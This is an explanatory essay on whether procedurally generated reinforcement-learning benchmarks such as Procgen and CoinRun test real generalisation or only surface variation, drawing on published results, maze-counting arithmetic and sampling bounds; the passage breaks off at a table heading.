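# Do Procedurally Generated Test Environments Measure Generalisation or Only Surface Variation?

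## What is a procedurally generated test, and what would it have to show?

In a procedurally generated test, a computer program assembles each instance from stock parts, rules and random choices, so nobody has to design each one by hand. Game designers have built dungeons and mazes this way since the late 1970s. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the technique to test whether a learning program can cope with situations that were not in its training. They now use it for tests ranging from small grid worlds to simulated physics and three-dimensional landscapes.

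A maze game from Procgen, a suite of sixteen generated video games, shows both why such tests are appealing and why their results are hard to interpret. The player is a mouse looking for cheese. According to *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022), the mouse has 500 steps, and before each one the program controlling it receives a small colour picture of the entire maze. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues trained programs on 200 mazes and tested them on new ones from the same source. With a standard training method, the average score was 9.1 out of 10 on the training mazes and 5.6 on the new ones, which means the program found the cheese in about 91% and 56% of them. Their own method scored 8.3 on new mazes, or about 83%.

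Part of the program's 83% comes from searching the maze, which is a different skill from planning a route. The score is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the program has learned to look at a maze and find a way through it. Zisselman and colleagues train ten neural networks to reach the cheese and one more to visit as many different places as it can. In a new maze, the program follows the cheese-seeking networks where enough of them agree on a move. Where they disagree, it explores for a few steps, which may bring it to a place where they do agree. The exploring network would score badly alone, since it learns to avoid the cheese (reaching it ends the game), so the other ten must be what gets the program to the cheese.

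The lower score, 5.6 out of 10 on new mazes, is only slightly better than what a program can get without seeing the maze. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, who built Procgen, measured this in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) by training programs with the picture blanked out. In the easy version of the maze game, which the figures above come from, those programs scored 5.

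A program that succeeds on new instances of a procedurally generated test may have learned the intended task. But the new instances may resemble the old ones in everything that matters, in which case the program can pass by coping with differences that have little to do with the task.

### Agents, rewards and levels

The program that controls the mouse is an agent. It picks actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each available move given what the agent has observed. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, which in the maze game is positive only when the mouse reaches the cheese. One play-through is an episode, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it, often with later rewards counting for less. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that adjust the policy by trial and error to increase the return, using only the rewards and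 no examples of correct moves.

Most of the game-playing agents in this field learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO runs the current policy for a while, then makes several passes over the recorded play, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering that of actions that turned out worse. Very large changes to these probabilities can ruin a working policy, so a clipping rule removes the incentive to shift them far in any one round.

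The program that builds the mazes is called the generator, and each maze is a level. The generator makes its "random" choices using a formula that starts from a single number, the seed, so the same generator with the same seed always builds exactly the same level. Researchers can therefore define a training set by listing seeds, and any seed not on the list gives an unseen level. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026), the agent trains on 200 levels of a Procgen game and then plays 100 unseen levels from the same generator.

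### Why researchers turned to generated levels

For a long time, reinforcement learning researchers tested agents on the same games they had trained on. The standard benchmark was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari console games. An Atari game presents nearly the same screens on every play-through, so an agent can do well either by learning to play or by more or less memorising a sequence of moves, and the score doesn't show which it did. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), written by the organisers of a 2020 competition on Procgen, called this a significant flaw in such a widely used benchmark.

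Some researchers tried to repair the Atari tests, for instance by making the console occasionally repeat the agent's last action, or by playing natural video behind the game. Cobbe and colleagues considered these remedies superficial because the agent still meets almost identical situations repeatedly. To show how misleading a fixed game can be as a test, they ran their own generated games in the Atari manner. Each episode began on the same first level, an agent that completed a level moved on to the next in a fixed order, and a failure ended the episode. In most of the games, the agents became competent on the first several levels. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, drawn afresh from the generator, the agents performed far worse. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

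Memorising can be more complex than repeating a list of moves. Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and the cheese in the maze game from view and gave the agent a memory. They reasoned that such an agent could bump around until it recognised which training maze it was in, then walk the route it knew. The agent succeeded 85% of the time on 128 training mazes, but on new mazes it did about as well as random moves. This pair of scores fits their explanation well, and the training score alone would not have shown that the agent's knowledge consisted of 128 particular mazes.

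The obvious cure is to test agents on levels they have not seen, but hand-made games have too few levels. An earlier benchmark divided the levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* into a training set and a test set. Cobbe and colleagues recount that agents learned so little from the small training set that progress was hard to measure. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) reports that networks trained on a single level usually fail on others, but that for some games, training on generated levels lets them handle new levels of the same kind. A generator can supply as many levels as an experimenter wants for both training and testing. CoinRun, a generated platform game, and later the rest of Procgen were built to do this.

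### Levels as contexts

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave a single formal description of these tests in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no further training on the test levels.

A Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning task, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action. A contextual Markov decision process adds a context *c*, which the simulator draws before each episode and keeps fixed until the episode ends. The context determines everything about the level except the set of actions: where things are at the start, how the world reacts, what the agent sees and what earns a reward. In Procgen the context is the seed. In other test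 suites it is a parameter vector, a short list of numbers and settings such as object colours or the camera angle. A game with all its possible levels is a single contextual process, and one level is that process with the context fixed. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates machine-learning research tasks for AI systems, defines procedural generation in the same terms.

An experiment needs two sets of contexts, one for training and one for testing. Write $R(\pi, C)$ for the average return of a policy $\pi$ over the levels in a set $C$. In slightly simplified notation, the generalisation gap is then

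$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

In the maze game, the gap is 9.1 − 5.6 = 3.5 points for the standard agent and 9.6 − 8.3 = 1.3 points for the agent that wanders when uncertain. A small gap is a good sign only if both returns are high, because an agent that moves at random will also have almost no gap.

The agent need not know the context. In the maze game it sees only the picture that the seed produces, not the seed itself, but with 200 training mazes the picture can be enough to tell one maze from another. The agent in the hidden maze apparently inferred the context from its collisions. A memoriser is a policy that works out which training context it is in and then applies the answer for that context. It has no answer for some of the contexts in $C_{\text{test}}$, so a large gap between training and test performance reveals the memorisation.

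The formula contains no term for how the levels differ. Kirk and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about what the levels of one process have in common, and point out that one could design a process in which no amount of practice on some levels helps on the others. At the other extreme, a generator could produce a million levels that differ only in the shade of the background. The gap is well defined in both cases but would mean something quite different in each.

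Kirk and colleagues sort the possible differences by the part of the process they affect. Of the 55 environments they examined, 42 vary the state (where things are at the start, including the layout), 29 vary the observation (how things look), 20 vary the reward and 19 vary the dynamics, such as the physics. Most vary more than one. The imbalance is partly because rearranging or repainting objects is easier than writing a simulator with adjustable physics. A test may therefore vary looks and layout a great deal in ways that have little to do with the ability its users want to measure.

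### Three ways to choose the test levels

The experimenter chooses how far the test levels lie from the training levels. Kirk and colleagues explain this with an agent in a simulated world where friction and gravity can change. Each is a factor of variation, a named property that differs between levels. During training, the agent meets friction values from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, and gravity values from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. It never meets a level in which both are below 1. On a chart of friction against gravity, the training levels form two sides of a square.

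| Kind of test | Friction | Gravity | What the agent has met before |
|---|---|---|---|
| New samples from the same distribution | 0.5 | 1 | Both values, in this kind of pairing |
| Combination holdout | 0.5 | 0.5 | Each value, but never the two together |
| Extrapolation | 1.1 | 1.5 | Neither value |

The least demanding of these tests draws new levels from the training distribution. An agent that has memorised particular levels will fail it, but one that passes may still have learned nothing that works outside the two lines it trained on. It might have learned one way of moving for slippery floors and another for weak gravity, but nothing that works when both occur. That agent would fail a combination holdout, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation, because every test level pairs values that appeared only separately in training. Extrapolation takes at least one factor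 outside its training range. Friction of 0.2 with gravity of 0.5 would count, even though the agent trained with that gravity.

The difficulty of the harder tests depends on the training as much as on the test levels. If friction and gravity had varied together during training, even over a narrow range, the agent would have had some evidence that they can, and both combination holdout and extrapolation would be easier. Friction comes in degrees, so an agent can in principle continue a trend, but colour schemes and types of monster have no such order. Kirk and colleagues rank extrapolation to an unfamiliar value of an unordered factor as the hardest case. They see no reason to expect ordinary reinforcement learning to extrapolate without help, such as built-in knowledge or the chance to adapt during play. Failure on an extrapolation test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because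 an agent that plans routes well may still fail at a locked door if it has never met one.

A generator that accepts only a seed limits the experimenter to the mildest test. If it also accepted parameters for friction and gravity, the experimenter could leave one corner of the friction-gravity square out of training and test there. Some levels from new seeds may well contain new combinations, but someone would have to label the levels or examine the generator's code to identify them. Procgen uses seeds, so a standard Procgen score measures performance on new samples from the same distribution.

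### Surface and structural variation

Whether a difference between levels tests anything depends on the ability someone wants to credit to the agent. The difference is structural variation if an agent needs that ability to handle it, and surface variation otherwise.

Suppose a generator repaints the walls of a maze in every new level. If the claim is that the agent plans routes, the repainting is surface variation, because an agent that has learned a fixed series of turns and learned to ignore colour will pass every repainted copy. If the claim is that the agent has robust vision, and can tell a wall from a corridor under any decoration, the same repainting is structural, because coping with it is the ability in question. Whether a variation is surface or structural therefore depends on the claim as well as the generator, and people who disagree about whether a test measures generalisation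 often have different claims in mind.

The distinction is also independent of the three kinds of test, so a test that is further from the training levels is not necessarily more relevant. Testing an agent on wall colours that never occurred in training is extrapolation, but the new colours are still surface variation if the claim is about route planning. A maze with a new layout in the old colours may be a serious test of planning, even though it is only another sample from the same distribution as the training levels.

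Results from Procgen suggest that the difference exists in practice for today's learning methods, as well as in the definitions. In BigFish, one of the suite's games, the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. Colours vary between levels but do not affect which fish are edible, so an agent does well to ignore them. Zisselman and colleagues compare standard PPO with IDAAC, a method that, among other changes, trains the agent to disregard features irrelevant to the task. After training on 200 levels, PPO averaged 2.9 on new BigFish levels and IDAAC averaged 18.5. Both averaged 5.6 on new mazes. The researchers' explanation is that the features that differ between mazes are the ones the solution depends on, so the agent cannot safely ignore them. Because IDAAC changes more than one thing about the training, the BigFish gain cannot be attributed entirely to ignoring appearances. Still,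 the lack of improvement on mazes is hard to reconcile with the idea that coping with unseen levels is a single skill that a better method improves everywhere.

Even new maze layouts, which look like the clearest case of structural variation for a claim about planning, qualify only under some test conditions. Zisselman and colleagues compared their wandering network with the old rule of keeping one hand on the wall, which they treat as a nearly ideal way to explore a maze. A mouse that follows this rule does no planning, but in a maze without loops it will pass through every corridor, given enough steps, and find the cheese in any layout the generator can produce. An agent that relies on remembered routes will fail in a new layout, but a wall-follower will not. New layouts are therefore structural variation for route planning only if the test also rules out patient search, for example by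 limiting steps to about the length of the shortest route or by lowering the score for every detour.

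## How does a generator make so many levels, and how different are they?

A generator turns a seed into a level by making a series of random choices. When the choices are independent, the number of possible levels is the product of the number of options for each choice, so a short program with little artwork can produce millions of levels. How much the levels differ in the abilities an agent needs to solve them depends instead on which choices the program makes at random and which its author fixed in advance.

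### From a seed to a level

Most generators for game-like tests follow roughly the same steps. The program draws or receives a seed, which starts its random-number formula. It then builds a layout, places the agent, the goal and any obstacles in it, picks images for them, and makes sure a player can finish the level. Cobbe and colleagues document how each of the sixteen Procgen games does this.

The maze game builds its layouts with Kruskal's algorithm, a 1956 method for connecting all the points of a network at the lowest total length. The program starts with walls around every cell. It then goes through the interior walls in random order, removing a wall only if no open route yet connects the cells on either side. A 4 by 4 grid has 24 interior walls, and the program always removes 15 of them, because each removal joins two separate regions and it takes 15 joins to turn 16 cells into one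 region. The finished maze has no loops and exactly one route between any two cells.

CaveFlyer, where the player steers a spaceship through tunnels, generates its caves with a different method, a cellular automaton. In the usual version of this technique, the program fills a grid at random with rock and open space, then repeatedly changes each square to match most of its neighbours. After a few rounds, caverns and passages form. Two of the platform games, Climber and Ninja, instead add platforms one at a time, each within reach of the last.

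The Procgen generators usually place objects at random, with equal probability for every valid position. A few games add restrictions, such as Miner, where nothing may start next to the player. The generators also pick backgrounds and object images from a stock that is larger in some games than in others. In several games the seed also determines later events, such as when enemies appear in the shooting game StarPilot. Once the seed is fixed, the same actions always have the same result.

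Random construction can produce levels that nobody can finish. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a grid world whose generator places blocks at random and sometimes cuts off the goal. A generator can test each level and throw away the impossible ones, or follow building rules that rarely produce them. Procgen relies mostly on building rules. Kruskal's algorithm connects every cell, and the generator for Heist, a game about stealing a gem from behind coloured locks, places locks and keys only where the level stays solvable. Cobbe and colleagues don't strictly guarantee that every level is solvable, but they believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game are.

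### Counting the mazes

A small maze shows how quickly the levels multiply. With 2 by 2 cells there are four interior walls, and a maze without loops leaves exactly one of them standing, so there are four possible mazes. For larger grids, the count comes from a classical result in graph theory, Kirchhoff's matrix-tree theorem. A layout that connects all the cells without loops is a spanning tree of the grid, and for a grid of *n* by *n* cells the number of spanning trees is

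$$T(n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}\left(4-2\cos\frac{\pi i}{n}-2\cos\frac{\pi j}{n}\right)$$

For *n* = 2 the formula has a single factor, 4, which matches the count by hand. The formula gives 192 layouts for 3 by 3 cells, 100,352 for 4 by 4, and 557,568,000 for 5 by 5.

Suppose a generator makes mazes of 4 by 4 cells, with the agent in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. It has 20 backgrounds, 10 wall textures and 8 images of the agent to choose from. The number of distinct levels is then

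$$100{,}352 \times 20 \times 10 \times 8 = 160{,}563{,}200$$

This is the generator's nominal variety. An agent that saw a new level every second would need about five years to see them all.

Yet the hand-on-the-wall rule solves every level. In each cell, the agent turns left if it can, otherwise goes straight, otherwise turns right, and turns back only at a dead end. To follow the rule, it has to tell a wall from an opening and remember which way it is heading, because "left" depends on the heading. In a maze without loops, the rule takes the agent through each of the 15 openings once in each direction, so after 30 moves it has visited every cell and is back at the start. In the worst layouts, it reaches the goal on move 24.

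Adding options for the parts of a level therefore multiplies the number of levels without multiplying the abilities an agent needs. A twenty-first background would add 8,028,160 levels but only one more picture for the agent to ignore. The artwork consists of 38 images that combine into 1,600 different looks, but an agent can in principle learn to handle the images one at a time. An agent can solve all 100,352 layouts by following the wall, unless a step limit stops it first. The shortest route in any of these mazes takes at most 14 moves, but following the wall sometimes takes more.

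A trained agent may not find a simple solution even if one exists. A neural network trained on a few hundred mazes may still perform poorly when the wall texture is new, and testing that may be useful. However, the number of levels, even 160 million, is no evidence of whether a test requires one ability or several.

Small changes to the generator can matter far more than new artwork because they can change what an agent must be able to do. Chaser, Procgen's version of *Ms. Pac-Man*, also builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, but its generator then removes walls until no dead ends remain, which creates loops. If the maze game did the same and could put the cheese anywhere, an agent that followed the wall might circle forever and never reach cheese in the middle. To search such a maze reliably, it would need a way to avoid repeating itself, such as remembering where it had been.

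### What all the levels have in common

A generator's author fixes many features that stay the same whatever the seed. All Procgen games use the same 15 actions and show the agent a 64 by 64 pixel image. Within one game, the rules and the kind of goal stay the same. Narrower regularities also appear in Cobbe and colleagues' descriptions of the games.

| Game | What the generator changes | What stays the same |
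|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Platform sections, crates, obstacles | The agent starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right |
| Maze | Size and layout | There is one piece of cheese, and reaching it is the only goal |
| Climber | Platforms, stars, monsters | The last platform always has a star |
| Jumper | Cave layout, obstacles | A compass on the screen shows the direction and distance of the carrot |
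| Miner | Positions of boulders, diamonds and the exit | The numbers of boulders and diamonds hardly vary |

An agent can rely on any of these regularities without losing points on unseen levels, because the unseen levels have them too. In CoinRun, heading right works as well as heading for the coin. Solvability is also a regularity, so an agent that has only played solvable levels has had no reason to learn to recognise an unsolvable one and give up.

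Some regularities are part of the intended task. In Heist, keys should open locks of their own colour in every level, unless the test is meant to measure how well an agent discovers new rules. Other regularities, like the position of the coin, are by-products of how someone wrote the generator. We can't tell from scores on that generator's levels which kind of regularity the agent has learned to use.

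### What the survey found to vary

About three quarters of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues vary the starting state, but only about a third vary the dynamics, which take more work to program. The imbalance is larger among environments that vary just one thing. Ten vary only the appearance, nine only the state, one only the dynamics, and none only the reward.

If one level rewards the agent for reaching a red door and the next for reaching a blue one, and nothing in the observation indicates which, no single policy can do well on both. A designer who varies the reward therefore has to give the agent some description of the current goal, for example in words, and the agent has to learn to use it. A few environments do this, including XLand, a suite of three-dimensional games that varies all four parts of the process.

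The survey counts an environment as varying a property however small the variation is, so one that moves the goal by one square and one that redraws the entire map both count as varying the state. Kirk and colleagues list Procgen as varying only state and appearance, although the line between state and dynamics can be hard to draw. In Procgen's BossFight, a duel with a large spaceship, the generator also sets the boss's health and the number of rounds.

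Tests that vary appearance can still be well designed. Cobbe and colleagues say that doing well in Procgen depends mainly on recognising the important objects and responding with the right movements. New images count as structural variation when the claim being tested is about that ability.

### How game designers judge variety

Game designers encountered the gap between nominal and useful variety before AI researchers did, because players complained of boredom. Kate Compton, an AI researcher and game developer who worked on *Spore*, a game with generated planets, gave the problem its best-known name, "10,000 bowls of oatmeal". *Why Oatmeal is Cheap* (Rabii and Cook, 2023) explains that every bowl of oatmeal is unique, but that doesn't make any of them interesting. *Practical procedural generation (for everyone!)* (Cross, 2017) reports a talk in which Compton argued that a few distinct items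 are worth more than a vast number that most players cannot tell apart. For *Spore*, she had looked through as many generated planets as she could and kept a list of the seeds that produced good ones.

Compton's test is whether people notice the difference between levels. Unlike a count of levels, it exposes a generator whose levels are technically unique but seem the same to people. It is a less reliable guide to whether an agent must act differently in each level. Two mazes that differ by a single wall look almost identical, but the shortest route through one may be useless in the other. Two copies of one maze, drawn as a snowfield and as a volcano, look completely different but have the same solution.

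Emily Short, who writes text for games, asks a better question for this purpose in her blog post *Bowls of Oatmeal and Text Generation* (2016), which is whether the generated material is connected to the workings of the game. She argues that players soon recognise unconnected material as decoration and look past it. Two Procgen games show the difference. In BigFish, only a fish's width determines whether the player can eat it, so the colours are decoration. In Plunder, a game about pirate ships, the generator decides which types of ship are enemies, and a sign in the corner of the screen shows which colour to shoot at. An agent that learned to ignore colour would do well in BigFish, but it would sink friendly ships in Plunder.

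Short also describes a case where combining parts does create new demands. Each game of the card game *Dominion* uses a different selection of cards, and a card's value depends on the others in the selection. The Peddler card can be pointless in one selection and a major source of points in another, so players have to work out a new strategy. Backgrounds and wall textures don't interact in this way. Whether players need more ability to handle the extra levels made by combining parts therefore depends on whether the parts change each other's use.

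Rabii and Cook offer a mathematical reason why designers so often end up with oatmeal. They measure how intricate a level is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program and input that together produce it. A thousand zeros have low complexity because a two-line program can print them, while the first thousand prime numbers need a longer one. Let *N* be the number of levels a generator can make, |*G*| the length of its code in bits, and *K*\* the complexity of its most complex level. For an idealised generator, in which every input has the same length and gives a different level, they prove that

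$$\log_2 N \;\le\; K^* \;\le\; |G| + \log_2 N$$

The upper limit holds because the generator's code and the right input are enough to reproduce any of its levels. The lower limit holds because there are fewer than *N* programs shorter than $\log_2 N$ bits, so at least one of the *N* levels needs a program of $\log_2 N$ bits or more.

A designer can raise the upper limit on complexity by writing more code or by adding random choices. Writing more code takes thought about what makes a good level. Adding random choices is easy, but each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of levels and raises the limit by only one bit. The 1,600 looks in the maze example raise $\log_2 N$ from about 16.6 to 27.3. Rabii and Cook conclude that oatmeal is common because it is easy to make. They contrast it with *Minecraft*, whose designers added villages to its generated worlds. The number of possible worlds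 stayed at 2<sup>64</sup>, one for each seed, but the designers probably had to put more knowledge into the code.

A level can be complex in this sense without being difficult for an agent. A wall covered in random dots takes a long program to reproduce, so it raises a level's complexity just as an elaborate puzzle does. The theorem explains why it is easy to generate large numbers of levels, but it can't be used to identify which levels need a new ability.

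*Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator* (Smith and Whitehead, 2010) introduced expressive range analysis, the standard way to measure what a generator produces. The analyst picks some measurable properties of a finished level, generates a large sample of levels, scores each one, and plots the scores as a two-dimensional histogram. Peaks show what the generator makes most often, and gaps show what it rarely or never makes. The analyst can then change the generator's settings and see how the histogram changes.

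Smith and Whitehead tried this on Launchpad, their own generator for platform games, using 10,000 levels for most of the plots. To measure linearity, they fitted a straight line through the midpoints of a level's platforms and averaged the platforms' distances from it. To measure leniency, they scored each element of a level by how much harm it can do and added up the scores. A gap or an enemy counts as 1, a moving platform as −0.5, and a jump with no gap beneath it as −1, so a high total means an unforgiving level.

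The histogram showed that Launchpad was strongly biased towards levels whose platforms lay along a line, which its makers had not expected. They traced this to a late addition that slightly raised the chance of the program repeating an element it had already used. They had wanted visible patterns like those in *Super Mario World*, but repeated upward jumps also formed long straight slopes. They said they would never have noticed such a far-reaching effect without the analysis.

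The method's results depend on which properties are chosen. In the maze example, the shortest route from corner to corner can only be 6, 8, 10, 12 or 14 moves long, so a histogram of route lengths would sort all 160,563,200 levels into five columns. A histogram of background brightness could be spread much more widely, but it would describe only the artwork. Rabii and Cook call the need for good metrics a major weakness of this kind of analysis, because choosing them takes a deep understanding of the game. In the textbook chapter *Evaluating content generators*, Shaker, Smith and Yannakakis therefore also discuss giving players questionnaires. These can reveal sameness that no metric was designed to detect, but they measure people's experience rather than an agent's needs.

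Smith and Whitehead also examined Launchpad more simply, by asking which levels its algorithm rules out. Launchpad's levels test timing, and the player never has to look for a hidden area, choose between two paths or turn around. A histogram of linearity and leniency could not have shown this, even with a larger sample, because neither measure reflects path choice. Anyone who wanted to use Launchpad to test navigation would have had to learn from the algorithm that its levels don't require any.

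## How are the standard tests built, and what do they establish?

Researchers at OpenAI built CoinRun and then Procgen to find out whether game-playing agents memorise their training levels, and how many levels an agent must train on before what it learns works on new ones. They answered both questions well in their experiments, but these questions are narrower than whether an agent can navigate or plan.

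### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a platform level and tries to reach a coin at the far right. The character dies if it touches an obstacle, and the only reward is for reaching the coin. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the game simple enough for standard methods to master, given enough training levels and time. So if an agent failed on unseen levels, the cause was more likely too few training levels than the difficulty of the game.

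The researchers trained nine agents, eight of them on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and the ninth on a new level in every episode. Each agent learned by PPO for 256 million steps. The researchers then recorded how often it reached the coin in 10,000 episodes on its training levels and 10,000 on unseen ones. They ran the experiment five times with fresh training sets. They also tried two neural networks, a small three-layer one that earlier researchers had used for Atari games and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. The table shows the average percentage of levels completed.

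| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| New level every episode | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

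The agents trained on 100 levels completed over 99% of them but only about 67% of unseen levels. They had plenty of practice, probably playing each level around 20,000 times, since the ninth agent got through about two million levels in its 256 million steps. Training on a larger set of levels for the same number of steps raised success on unseen levels to 88% for the small network and 98% for the deeper one.

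The deeper network had no advantage over the small one with 100 training levels, but with 4,000 it completed over 17 percentage points more of the unseen levels. The small network's success on training levels fell from 99% to about 89% as the training set grew, and even with unlimited training levels it completed only 90% of unseen ones. Apparently it could memorise 100 levels but could not represent a policy good enough for all levels. Comparing scores on training and unseen levels distinguishes this failure from memorising, because an agent whose network is too small does about equally badly on both.

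Cobbe and colleagues then fixed the training set at 500 levels and tried four forms of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting the peculiarities of its training data. They penalised large connection weights, switched off random parts of the network during training, covered random rectangles of the picture with random colours, and rescaled the network's internal signals. All four helped. Combining three of them worked only slightly better than using one, so the researchers suspected that the techniques address similar causes of failure.

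Adding randomness to the agent's behaviour helped more than any of these techniques. One version sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one, and another encouraged the agent during training to vary its choices. Random actions presumably push an agent off the routes it has memorised, although the researchers did not test that explanation.

They also repeated the main experiment on two games in which the agent needs memory. In RandomMazes, the agent sees only the 9-by-9 patch of squares around it. It needed about 64,000 training mazes before its success rate on unseen mazes came within one percentage point of its rate on training mazes. In CoinRun, the deeper network had reached that point with 8,000 levels. The number of levels needed to prevent memorising therefore depends on the game, and researchers have to measure it for each one.

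The second game, CoinRun-Platforms, has several coins scattered over a larger level. It provides the best evidence that agents learn something the levels have in common. With 100 training levels, the agent averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on unseen ones. With 1,600, the training score fell to 10.4, as expected of an agent with more to memorise. But with still larger sets the training score rose again, reaching 16.0 when every level was new.

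An agent that only memorises should not improve when it has more levels to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues think the agent learns skills on the easier levels that help it with the harder ones. Those skills must work on more than one level, but the scores don't show what they are. In the original CoinRun, a habit of running right and dodging obstacles would be enough. Other researchers later tested this possibility by moving the coin.

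### From one game to sixteen

CoinRun was only one game, and its makers doubted that it was representative, so they added fifteen more to form Procgen. *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the suite, argues that because the levels keep changing, "overfitting to narrow regions in state space will not suffice". An agent that has learned what to do in only a few situations will soon meet one it cannot handle.

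Cobbe and colleagues tested this on all sixteen games with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, training each agent for 200 million steps. In almost every game, agents badly overfitted small training sets, doing far better on those levels than on unseen ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 levels. According to OpenAI, agents needed 500 to 1,000 levels in every game before they could generalise to new ones. In many games, training scores also rose once the training set was large enough, as they had in CoinRun-Platforms.

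These results determined the standard test. The hard version trains an agent on 500 levels of a game for 200 million steps, which takes about 24 hours on one graphics processor. The easy version uses 200 levels and 25 million steps, and takes about three hours. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 levels because generalisation begins at around that number. With far fewer, most methods would do badly on unseen levels, and with 100,000, an ordinary method would already do as well on unseen levels as on its training levels. With about 500, a method that learns more from the same levels should score visibly better.

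To combine games with different scoring systems, they rescale the average return *R* in each game:

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest achievable return, or an estimate of it. $R_{\min}$ is the return of an agent trained on blank images, which may differ from the return from random moves. In the easy maze game these limits are 10 and 5, so the standard agent's return of 5.6 on new mazes gives a normalised score of 0.12. The agent that explores when uncertain has a return of 8.3, which gives 0.66. The suite's overall score is the average of the normalised scores across the games.

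Cobbe and colleagues used the suite to study network size. They compared IMPALA-CNN with versions two and four times as wide, the widest having about sixteen times as many parameters. The larger networks needed less training and did better on unseen levels, though the gains varied by game. The small Atari network, which had reached 90% in CoinRun, hardly learned anything in this suite.

PPO was more consistent across the suite than Rainbow, a method that learns to estimate how much return each action will bring, but Rainbow was clearly better in several games. A researcher who had tested on only one game could have concluded that either method was better, depending on the game.

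### The competition and its withheld games

In 2020, the NeurIPS machine-learning conference hosted a competition on Procgen. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* reports that 545 people registered and that the organisers evaluated 4,805 submissions. The organisers also wrote four new games, Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone, and never gave participants access to them.

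The agents did train on these games. Participants submitted the code that trains an agent, and the organisers ran it separately on each game. In the generalisation part of the competition, each agent trained for 8 million steps on 200 levels of a game, and the organisers then tested it on 1,000 randomly chosen levels of the same game. The organisers withheld the games from the participants, who therefore could not adjust their code to suit them. The competition thus tested whether a learning method works on games its designers have never seen, not whether an agent trained on one game can play another.

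The final score was an average over all twenty games, so the withheld games counted for a fifth of it. The winning team, TRI, scored 0.608, while the organisers' version of PPO scored 0.200. MSRL came second with 0.529. It left the basic PPO algorithm unchanged, but penalised large weights and searched extensively for better settings, including network size. Those adjustments closed about four fifths of the gap between the organisers' version and the winner. A low score on unseen levels may therefore reflect poorly chosen settings, so it is weak evidence that a method cannot generalise.

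The other part of the competition also allowed 8 million steps but did not limit the number of training levels. The winner scored 0.768, and the rankings differed considerably. João Schapke, who competed alone, came second with unlimited levels and eighth with 200, while MSRL came seventh with unlimited levels and second with 200. Learning quickly from a stream of new levels is evidently a somewhat different skill from learning from a few levels without memorising them.

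### What a thousand test levels can establish

Suppose a researcher tests a finished agent on 1,000 levels that the generator has drawn independently, and scores each level 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let *p* be the agent's true success rate over everything the generator produces, and $\hat p$ the rate measured on a sample of *n* levels. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two are far apart:

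$$P\left(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin that holds with 95% confidence:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

The margin is 13.6 percentage points with 100 levels, 4.3 with 1,000, and 1.4 with the 10,000 episodes used for CoinRun. The formula doesn't include the number of levels the generator could make, so 1,000 independent draws are as informative about a generator with billions of levels as about one with a few million. This is an advantage over hand-made tests, whose levels are not random draws from any larger collection.

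The guarantee applies only to a single agent chosen before the test. A researcher who tries ten agents on the same 1,000 levels and reports the best one needs a margin of error of 5.5 points, because that agent may have been lucky with those levels. The competition's organisers ran each finalist's code three times and kept the highest score, which probably inflated all the scores a little.

The margin also doesn't include variation between training runs. In CoinRun, the deeper network's success rate on unseen levels had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points across five runs, each trained on 100 levels. Evaluating a learning method therefore requires several trained agents as well as many test levels.

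Even when all the conditions hold, *p* describes only this generator, and it weights each kind of level by how often the generator makes it. If one level in a thousand contains a trap that always defeats the agent, a test of 1,000 levels has a 37% chance of containing no such level. If one does appear, it lowers the measured success rate by only 0.1 points. The inequality gives no information about levels the generator never makes. It also doesn't distinguish between strategies: if a mouse usually finds the cheese by following the wall, its success rate gets the same 4.3-point margin of error as that of a mouse that plans its route.

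### What a seed cannot vary

Kirk and colleagues point out that a researcher can change little in a test whose generator accepts only a seed. The sensible choice of test levels is always the full range that the generator produces, or a sample of it, so the researcher only has to decide how many levels to train on. Kirk and colleagues describe three options for that number.

| Training levels | Tests that use this option | What success on unseen levels would show |
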